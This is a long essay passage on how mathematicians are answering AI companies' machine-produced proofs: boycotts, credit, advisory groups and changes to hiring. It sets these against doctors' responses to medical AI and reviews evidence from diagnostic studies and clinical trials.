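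Outsiders can also often act on a conjecture before anyone has proved it, or find a way round it, but a patient with an untreatable cancer has no similar workaround. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Programmers adopted a randomised version that doesn't depend on the hypothesis and is almost never wrong, so they didn't have to wait for a proof.

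Delay does much less harm in mathematics. If a better treatment arrives a year late, particular people die or stay ill during that year. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, and it would be hard to name anyone outside mathematics and neighbouring fields who was worse off for it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the Royal Society meeting that OpenAI's partial result on the hypothesis was the most important in analytic number theory for a century, but he was judging its value to number theory.

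An economist might answer that this counts only the benefits we can see. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Tyler Cowen (2026) appeals to Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who warned against judging a policy by its visible effects alone. Cowen expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, most of which today's economists cannot foresee. He also finds the prospect disturbing, because much of his own status depends on a way of thinking that people may no longer need to learn, but he doesn't treat this as a reason to stop it. If the comparison with doctors holds, mathematicians should take the same attitude, and Cowen's case for it is more persuasive because he expects to lose status himself.

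But harms can be unseen too. A student may leave mathematics because a model solved their thesis problem, or someone may now keep a good question private. Nobody knows how large the unseen effects are on either side. That uncertainty is a reason not to impose a ban, which would also stop uses that nobody has thought of yet, whereas universities can help students without stopping anyone from using AI.

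These points make the doctor argument weaker for pure mathematics than for medicine, but they don't justify exclusion. The science writer Matt von Hippel thinks mathematicians are unlikely to lose their jobs while universities need people to teach. He expects many of them to lose their sense of purpose, and to find that friends in other fields don't really understand. That loss is serious, and it's reasonable to want help with it, but it's a poor reason to forbid a physicist to use a program to evaluate an integral.

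### What the objectors ask for

The argument concludes that mathematicians may not keep AI out to protect themselves. None of the published documents proposes this or gives self-protection as a reason. In the declaration that Tao reproduced, the medallists presented the companies' race as part of a wider problem that affects other professions and all of society. The AHM appeals to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public interest. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* connects the Leiden Declaration with Aristotle's idea that justice is the common advantage, and treats the tech industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians as a political programme of its own.

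A profession that claims to speak for the public deserves some suspicion, and doctors have made the same claim to defend their own monopoly. Like Doğan, the computational biologist Lior Pachter criticises mathematicians themselves. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he argues that they haven't nurtured students and ideas with the great care that the medallists describe.

One mathematician makes no appeal to the public. In an anonymous essay, also in Planet Musings, an early-career researcher writes that the only application of mathematics worth caring about is feeding one's family, and that the AHM forgets this. They argue that anyone who has to choose between using AI and letting their family starve will use AI. People who compare mathematicians with doctors condemn this motive, but the researcher doesn't want to keep AI out. In one month they solved so many open problems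 with ChatGPT Pro that publishing everything would have meant ten papers in a semester. They want universities to say what now counts as research, so that they know how to get tenure.

The objectors want credit and consent, and the comparison with doctors has almost no force against those demands. Suppose a company trained a diagnostic AI on doctors' case notes without permission, and the doctors complained. Hardly anyone would say that patients' interest in good diagnosis made the complaint illegitimate. The company might owe the doctors payment or credit, and patients would still have the AI.

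The comparison with doctors has a little more force against abstention. A doctor has accepted responsibility for a particular patient, and would let that patient down if they refused to consult a much better diagnostic system because they find diagnosing fulfilling. A refusal by all doctors to help build such a system would also be hard to defend if it delayed the system by years.

Mathematicians have no patients, and a boycott by them would probably delay very little, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. At the Royal Society, Timothy Gowers asked what mathematicians should do if AI no longer needs them. That possibility should worry anyone hoping to win concessions through a boycott, but it also makes a boycott unlikely to deprive the public of much.

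### Evidence before use

The comparison can also favour the objectors. Doctors may insist on evidence that a machine is safe before anyone uses it on patients, and they would be right to insist even if the machine later proved excellent. Mathematicians could ask for something similar.

Mathematicians can ask for stronger evidence of correctness than doctors can. A clinical trial shows how a treatment did on average among its participants, whereas a Lean check shows that a particular theorem is true, provided the theorem was stated correctly in Lean. But not all of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, and The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) notes corrections and withdrawals among them. Mathematicians can ask for a check before anyone relies on such a paper, as doctors can ask for a trial. But an engineer who needs a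 proof that an encryption scheme is secure can ask for a check without the profession's help.

Medicine also guards against hidden failures. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance, so that a company can't run ten trials and publish only the one that worked. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained the day after the release that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the model's architecture and training, or how often it failed.

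Hidden failures matter a great deal when judging a drug, because one good trial in ten may be luck. They don't matter for a theorem, since a proof found on the ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. But they do matter for judging the model, which was Marcus's concern. He could not tell whether OpenAI had taken a real step towards general intelligence or had cleverly exploited a subject in which software can check the answers. A hospital considering the same model for diagnosis would need to know which it was.

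Regulators also look at side effects, and a flood of papers may be one. Strassler found most of the October papers so long and technical that they seemed close to useless. He fears that tens of thousands of them a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt. This is probably the objectors' best example of harm to the public, since physicists and engineers need a literature that people can use. But mathematicians can ignore papers in a way that patients can't ignore side effects. Referees have less choice about what reaches them, but OpenAI put its papers in a repository instead of sending them to journals.

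The comparison with medicine fits the disruption to junior researchers less well. A drug regulator weighs harm to patients and would not count a surgeon's lost career as a side effect. By that standard, junior researchers' losses are no reason to keep results from the public. Some advance warning would do outsiders almost no harm, though, because few of these results are urgent.

### Obsolete skills and changing understanding

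Timothy Nguyen, whose reply to the medallists appeared in Proofs and Prompts, thinks their objections will seem less convincing over time. Finding longitude at sea was once a major scientific problem, and institutions offered rewards for solving it. Atomic clocks and GPS now let anyone find their position without expertise, and nobody regrets that the problem became easy. Nguyen thinks that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, we will have learned something about those problems.

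This is right for outsiders. Sailors wanted to know their position, and GPS gives it to them. But mathematicians may want something other than the theorem. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, and human understanding its product. On this view, using AI is like being given your longitude when you wanted to learn astronomy. Collas overstates the point, because the specialists who worked with Schwartz had a use for the theorems and proofs. But it is a good answer for mathematicians who did want the understanding.

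Even navigation is a skill that some people miss. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly for fear that an attack could disable GPS.

*The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) makes a humbler comparison, with browsing in university libraries. People who went to a library for one book often found a more interesting one beside it, and libraries worried about losing this when searching moved online. Joshua Gans, an economist, remembers the experience fondly but hasn't set foot in a library for decades. Quite a few mathematicians may likewise come to miss proving theorems unaided without wanting to give up AI to go back to it.

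Nguyen also argues that understanding itself changes. Mathematicians once proved things by geometric construction, later by symbolic calculation, and more recently with the help of computers, and he sees building on machine-checked theorems as another such step. He calls understanding a luxury in some sense, and thinks that those who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds them.

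Truth alone is worth less than this suggests. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satire on the October release, the theoretical physicist Gambhir (2026) brings up the library that Jorge Luis Borges imagined in 1941, which holds every possible book. Every theorem is therefore in there somewhere with a correct proof, and the librarians despair because they can't find the books worth reading. OpenAI's papers are much better than that, since each one addresses a question that some mathematician thought worth asking. But the mathematician had to understand a good deal to ask it. Nguyen's argument also depends on people like that, because he values the truths "that we find useful", and somebody has to work out which those are.

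Nguyen expects that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, and those mathematicians will need a reason to do that work. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, worries in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that AI will produce more results while weakening the incentive to understand them. Sadhukhan has written papers with substantial AI help and reports that the experience is different from making a discovery oneself. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the worry fits what is known about hiring, which rewards new results far more than explanations of old ones.

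Perhaps the best reply to Nguyen is that a forecast doesn't settle what anyone should do. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) of Princeton complains that people keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if mathematicians were spectators. He thinks they should ask instead what they want to happen. Nguyen may well be right that mathematicians in 2050 will find the medallists' objections quaint, but that wouldn't determine which problems a mathematician in 2026 should work on, or whether to work on them unaided. Mathematicians can answer Braverman's question only for themselves, and an engineer with a different purpose can answer it differently.

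### The taxpayer's claim

Another argument against resisting is that governments fund a good deal of mathematics. If a model can settle a question with a few hours of computing, taxpayers may ask why they should support someone who spends three years on it by hand. Unlike the comparison with doctors, this is a serious objection to abstaining from AI. The freedom to work unaided doesn't include a right to a salary for it, so a mathematician on a public grant has to justify that choice in a way an amateur doesn't.

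The usual justification is that the money pays for training as well as answers. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, says 10% or less of science and engineering PhDs go into academia. The rest work elsewhere, often in industry, and take with them what they learned from years on a hard problem. They wouldn't get that training if a model solved the problem for them. If the public is mainly paying for trained people, it may not matter much that a machine could have proved the theorem first. But this argument holds only if people learn more by working unaided, which universities could test.

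Taxpayers also have a claim on the AI companies, whose models learned mathematics partly from publicly funded papers. If public funding entitles taxpayers to efficiency from a professor, it seems to entitle them to open results and proper credit from OpenAI.

Money saved on mathematicians also might not go to something more useful. According to Natelson, the US National Science Foundation committed only $6.37 billion of the more than $8 billion in its 2026 budget, and made about 5,000 fewer awards than in a typical year between 2021 and 2024. He blames the executive branch's hostility to research funding, not AI.

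In September Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and that he would prove any future ones for enjoyment or edification. Taxpayers have good reason to pay for the edification if it reaches students. Paying for the enjoyment is harder to justify, although governments subsidise orchestras and opera houses on roughly those grounds.

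## Positions in between: setting conditions and changing the profession

Many mathematicians dislike how AI companies behave but expect AI to do most of the proving from now on, regardless of what anyone signs. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future*, an essay on what the profession should do next, that "there is no button to opt out." These mathematicians mostly want a say in the terms on which AI is used. Some hope to get the companies to accept conditions, and others would rather change the universities and journals that mathematicians run themselves.

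### Why Timothy Gowers did not sign

At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61, and he wanted to know why no gap is itself a cube. He noticed that the gaps between those gaps, 12, 18 and 24, go up by 6 each time. Eventually he found that if you start with the *n*th powers and take gaps *n* times, you always reach the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He never turned this into a proof of Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later met them in his lessons.

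Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, tells this story to support the medallists' point that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But he disagreed with them about what mathematicians want. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which Gowers thinks describes one end of a spectrum. At the other end are people who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He thinks the mixture has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He also feared that mathematicians might become bitterly divided.

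If Gowers is right about the spectrum, some mathematicians stand to lose more than the letter suggests. When a company pays people to explain a machine's proof, those who wanted to understand the theorem get much of what they were after, but those who wanted to solve it themselves get nothing.

Gowers agrees that there is a crisis, but he suspects that most of those who signed care less about any one person's understanding than about what mathematicians understand collectively. In an earlier post, written in July and quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he feared that the literature might grow enormously while no community of experts shared an understanding of any part of it. Most of mathematics would then resemble the fields that survive only in decades-old papers that nobody reads.

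A field can die this way without AI. Early in his career, William Thurston proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the subject.

Gowers found significant overlap between his view and that of Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He expects mathematicians to avoid the worst, but only if their institutions change. Otherwise, human understanding could stall, and perhaps mathematical progress too. In an article on an August meeting of leading mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Litt raised the possibility that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost". The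 medallists mostly blame the companies' race, whereas Litt sees much of the danger in universities, where mathematicians can do something about it.

Some readers will question Gowers's independence because he has contacts at OpenAI, early access to some of its models and free use of the expensive ones. He says the company has never paid him, and he also has a reason to resent its success. His research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove them without using any of the group's insights.

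### Jacob Tsimerman's forecast

Tsimerman didn't sign the letter either, and Gowers says his own attitude to mathematics is very similar to Tsimerman's. In the week he received his Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do, and that he mostly wanted people to grapple with this. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports his estimate that AI might be better at proving things within two years, and strictly better at every aspect of mathematics within five.

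He said this in July. By late November, Alpöge and Claude had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so the two-year forecast looks cautious. The five-year forecast is harder to judge, because it covers choosing definitions, posing questions and explaining answers.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. He says that as AI improves, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail. They have done this before. In 2014 Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted that if machines took over much of what was then research, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation.

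Tsimerman thinks mathematicians are running out of positions like this to retreat to. He points out that people said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do competition problems but never research. His predictions have held up better than Deng's so far, but past failed predictions don't prove that the next one will fail. Greg Burnham, who studies AI capabilities at Epoch AI, thought over the summer that the evidence was consistent with AI either going on to invent new theories or hitting a ceiling. The theorems since then mostly answer questions that people had already asked, so they don't settle the matter.

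Tsimerman said he would support a total pause in AI development, though he doubted that one would happen. This counts against reading his forecast as advice to give up, as some people do, and makes it harder to dismiss him as a spokesman for his new employer, whose main business a pause would stop. He also doesn't think mathematics would end if AI overtook mathematicians, since "humans can keep doing math."

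### The Advisory Group and the October release

Gowers is one of the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), along with François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited the rest. The group has no power over decisions at any company.

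Hairer knew that companies could ignore the advice, and he expected them to spin whatever the group said for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because refusing would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch Luddites. He also thought he couldn't complain about poor scholarship after declining to say how to do better. Jerome Buzzi, commenting under Hairer's post, doubted that the advice would be useful. He wrote that if companies had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help meet them.

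In its first statement, of 29 September, AGMAI calls for the usual preprint, peer review and talks when some mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it. If nobody understands the proof, the company should do as much of a human author's work as its models can, and then pay people to develop the missing understanding.

OpenAI said that it drew on AGMAI's advice for the October release, while the AHM said that OpenAI ignored the group's central request, to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. AGMAI says its task in September was to advise OpenAI on how to release results that the company reported already having. The first principle in its statement was that a company with significant results should release them responsibly and "as soon as possible". Publishing the results therefore followed the group's advice, but OpenAI had produced them through the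 kind of testing that the group had asked companies to stop.

The advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) that the papers contain "tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written, and that some are wrong.

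### What the companies have conceded

The October release is the best test so far of whether a profession without legal power can obtain conditions:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on models closed to outside researchers | Published results from an internal model it had not released |
| Citation of the papers where ideas first appeared | Fell short of what mathematicians expect, according to Calegari, and promised better citations in future |
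| Readable papers in the normal style | Promised better writing in future |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| The model's name, prompts, time and cost for each result | Gave an average for computing time, but the model was still an unnamed internal one |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, though about 38 of those files did not state the paper's main theorem |
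| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |

OpenAI mostly made concessions that were easy. Counting attempts takes an afternoon, and a promise about future papers requires no action until the next release. It did not give up the testing itself, which is how it shows what its models can do.

Still, the mathematicians' demands had some effect. Ten days after the medallists' declaration, OpenAI was publicly working with a group it didn't control, and it waited another two weeks before publishing. Mathematicians have some leverage because a company that wants its theorems to count as achievements needs them to say the theorems are important. They have less leverage when a theorem is already famous. Everyone knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, so Anthropic didn't need anyone's endorsement. Its proof met the condition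 about formal checking better than almost anything else released this year, but Anthropic left the readable account to an outsider, Michael Rubinstein.

Competition makes companies less likely to accept any condition that takes time to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and a company that had held its proof back for a month to improve the writing would have come second. AGMAI seems to allow for this, since it accepts that a company may publish before formalising a proof if formalising would take unacceptably long. A rule that bound every company equally would remove the disadvantage of waiting, but only a government could impose one.

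Access may be easier to bargain for. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the group's advice, highlighted its remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. A company can do that without falling behind its competitors, though it may worry about rivals or misuse. The AHM's members would presumably not want such access.

### What mathematicians can change themselves

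Calegari concludes that mathematicians should put their effort into hiring, publishing and training, because they have much more control over these than over "trillion-dollar companies". He cites as a precedent the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for completing it in 1972 and announced success in 1983, though one case took another two decades.

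Calegari calls the classification of finite simple groups both a huge success and a failure, because most mathematicians then lost interest in finite groups, although rich questions remained. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set about rewriting the proof. Calegari thinks many fields now need similar work, and people who will announce that the subject is still open. Departments would have to reward people who do this with jobs.

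This may be too optimistic for some fields. Calegari works in the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other subjects, and he says OpenAI's papers made very little progress on its general problems. But he also quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies percolation, the mathematics of how things spread through random networks, as saying that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public was on OpenAI's list. Calegari admits that he can't say much about percolation.

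Etingof and Gerovitch give the fullest description of a changed profession. They want it to move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on proving things first and on publication records, and towards what they call intellectual agency, which includes judgement, vision and the ability to explain. They would have hiring committees give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work, because a paper no longer reliably shows what its author can do, and they would judge graduate students in similar ways. They also outline a research lab in which a group thinks together, uses AI carefully and checks what it produces. There would be plenty to do, such as repairing and formalising the existing literature.

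Hiring by conversation has drawbacks that they don't weigh in their summary of the proposal. People anywhere can read a paper, and a good one can get its author noticed even from an unknown university. A committee can't spend days talking to each of several hundred applicants, so it would need a quick way to choose whom to meet, and it would be tempted to go by reputation or a well-known supervisor. Conversations would also favor fluent, confident speakers over people who think slowly and well. These objections aren't decisive, because a publication list that anyone can produce with a chatbot would be useless for picking people, however fair it looked.

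Others want to keep written work at the centre but change what earns credit. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), by Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October also wanted less credit for being first, especially when someone could get the argument from an AI with little effort. The Harvard CMSA report suggests recognising an independent proof even when an AI's work overlaps it, which would help a student who lost a thesis problem in October. It adds that, for now, departments might accept job applications without future research plans.

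### Room for people who work without AI

Etingof and Gerovitch also want colleagues to respect mathematicians who don't use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan". The Harvard group recommended keeping ways to contribute to mathematics that don't depend on AI tools. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the practical reason that people who rely on their own creativity may still be needed in the long run. On this view, the public has an interest in keeping some of them as insurance.

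*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the opposing question of whether writing a paper without AI is a good use of money and effort if AI does certain tasks better and even helps people understand the mathematics. Part of its answer is that human traditions of thought are worth passing on to the next generation, even if mathematics could continue without people.

Respect may not be enough, however, to keep anyone in work. Baker (2026), who serves on several editorial boards, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that a consensus seems to be emerging that journals should mainly judge the quality of the mathematics itself. That is fair to readers, but it leaves unaided mathematicians competing with colleagues who use Claude or ChatGPT. If universities want to keep human expertise as insurance, they will have to count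 the expertise behind a slower paper when they hire.

### Who decides what matters

All these proposals depend on mathematicians being able to judge which work is worth rewarding. At the July congress in Philadelphia, Tao told colleagues to decide for themselves where to use AI. "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not," he said, in remarks published with the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) makes the more modest claim that mathematicians should help choose the questions put to AI. Somebody has to choose them because computing power, energy and the time to check arguments are limited.

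Mark Braverman gives the fullest defence of this role. He argues that for decades mathematicians could mostly judge a result by whether it solved a hard problem or moved towards an accepted goal. Once machines can produce such results on demand, deciding what counts as good research becomes a central part of the job. Outsiders will accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, but Braverman replies that moving them is their job. Appraisers, similarly, would not be to blame for marking down gold if alchemy made it easy to produce.

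This answers one accusation well, but not Tsimerman's. Mathematicians are entitled to change what they reward, so they can stop giving jobs for proofs that a machine can produce in an hour. But their claim that AI will never build theories is a prediction, and it could be wrong however they distribute jobs. The gold example is also awkward for their case, because appraisers report what buyers will pay rather than decide what gold is worth, and much of the money for mathematics comes from people who aren't mathematicians.

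Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually become better than people at formulating and ranking questions. Braverman thinks that wouldn't make a difference, because people are the reference point for judging questions. AI can help to explore and evaluate them, but it can't decide what matters to us.

He is right in one sense. A music service may predict better than you can which song you will love, but its prediction is correct only if you do love the song. Similarly, an AI could become excellent at predicting which conjectures mathematicians will find beautiful or fruitful without replacing the people who find them so. But an engineer can decide which theorems matter to engineering without asking a mathematician.

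But having the final say is of little use to people who can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose students choose their problems from a list that an AI has ranked, and the ranking is usually excellent. They could refuse any suggestion, but after a generation few students might know enough to judge when they should. Braverman says that a community is a credible reference point only when plenty of people are actively doing the work, and he wants mathematically trained people throughout government and industry so that society doesn't defer blindly to machines. A department that took this seriously would have to keep teaching students to prove things that a machine could prove, and then hire some of those students.

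## What patients gain or lose from medical AI

The comparison with doctors assumes that AI treats patients better than doctors do. If that's true, doctors who keep AI out of medicine are harming patients, but if it's false, or nobody knows yet, they may be protecting patients.

Whether medical AI appears to help patients depends a lot on what researchers measure. They can check whether an AI gets the right answer to a written case, whether clinicians make fewer mistakes when they use it, or whether patients live longer. Patients mostly care about living longer, but that takes years to measure, and most of the evidence so far is about how well AI answers written cases.

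### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft researchers published a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

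The hard cases are 304 medical puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, turns each one into a simulated consultation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the patient's real doctors never ran a test that is ordered, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that ordering the test was a mistake. Another model marks the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, since the patient would then get roughly the right treatment.

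In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, for example, while another looks for evidence against the favourite and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The Gatekeeper, answering for the patient from a file, confirmed it, though a real patient might have lied. The system then reached the right diagnosis for $795.

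The simulation also leaves out examining patients, choosing treatments and following up. Every patient in the *New England Journal* cases has something seriously wrong, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing dangerous, and a system that is excellent at rare diseases could still send many of them for scans they don't need.

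The doctors were also at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists and told them not to use search engines, partly because the answers are online. The best of them solved 41% of the cases. The *Science* study was fairer because it let some physicians use references, but it still compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams. A family doctor would normally, and often rightly, refer a baffling case to a specialist. So "83% against 36%" overstates how much a patient with a rare disease would gain. The gap between 80% and 47% on ordinary emergency cases probably matters more, because far more people have them.

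*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a *Science* study of OpenAI's older o1 model that included real patients' records from a working emergency department. At triage, when doctors know least, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced physicians. This is better evidence than a published puzzle because the records were as messy as real ones usually are. But the model only read the records, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. The summary recommends using such models for second opinions until someone tests them on patients as they arrive.

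A correct final diagnosis can also hide weak reasoning. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models accurately named the final diagnosis but were much worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider along the way, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Early in an illness, that list is often all a doctor has, and if it omits the disease, nobody may order the test that would have found it.

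Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients in emergency department waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

### Patients who consult a chatbot alone

The Gatekeeper answers every question accurately and in clinical language. Real people don't, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

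The largest test of this is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The study had 1,298 participants in Britain and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

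Models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The researchers read through 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbot sometimes gave misleading information. For example, two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

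The chatbots in the study date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking for details the patient left out, which is a large part of taking a medical history. But higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence of that, because the three models in the study already did very well when they had the whole scenario. Testing it would require repeating the experiment with new models and ordinary people.

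The study also compared chatbots with people looking things up for themselves, not with doctors. That is the right comparison for someone who can't get an appointment, for whom a chatbot only has to be better than a search engine. In this experiment it wasn't better, but it wasn't clearly more dangerous either.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

When patients struggle to use a chatbot, having a doctor use it for them doesn't always help as much as you would expect. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh of Stanford and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written carefully, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

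The doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that diagnosed better than they did. The researchers hadn't trained them to use it, and the prompt may explain some of the difference between their scores and the model's. A year later Goh's group ran a similar experiment with 92 doctors on treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. This time GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly what the model scored alone.

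Doctors can also trust an AI too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with what they believed was AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were correct about 82% of the time when the advice was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong.

These are small experiments on written cases or stored images. But they are evidence against a compromise that appeals to many people, in which the AI advises and the doctor always makes the final decision. Patients are worse off when a doctor overrules a better AI, and a doctor who defers to a mistaken AI doesn't protect them. The arrangement needs to be tested in trials like any other. Researchers have studied versions of it with real patients in Sweden and Kenya.

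### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs a network of 24-hour primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried for years to give its clinicians software that catches mistakes. Its first system used decision trees to show reminders for some common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the range of problems patients have. Penda then built an early assistant with a language model and found that the tool had to alert clinicians at the right moments without overwhelming them.

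*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which Penda wrote with OpenAI, covers the next version, called AI Consult. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it has found. The clinician decides how to respond. Penda gave the tool to some of its clinicians and not to others, and compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent physicians then read a sample of the records and marked the errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda's number of visits, this would mean about 22,000 fewer visits a year with a diagnostic error.

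This is some of the best evidence that a language model can improve care in a working clinic, but it has weaknesses. The physicians judged care from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. OpenAI also helped run this study of its own model. Patients with and without the tool didn't differ significantly in whether they later said they felt better. That isn't very surprising, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and only an enormous study could detect the few who were saved from a serious mistake.

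The Nairobi study establishes that the tool helped clinicians who kept their jobs and their authority. It does not support removing them, but it makes it hard to defend refusing to use such tools at all.

### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest evidence for medical AI comes from breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI or by two radiologists, as is usual in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

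The AI scored each scan for risk, so that one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. Every scan still had a human reader, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. For most scans, the trial therefore compared one radiologist using AI with two working without it. It didn't measure how well the AI would do alone.

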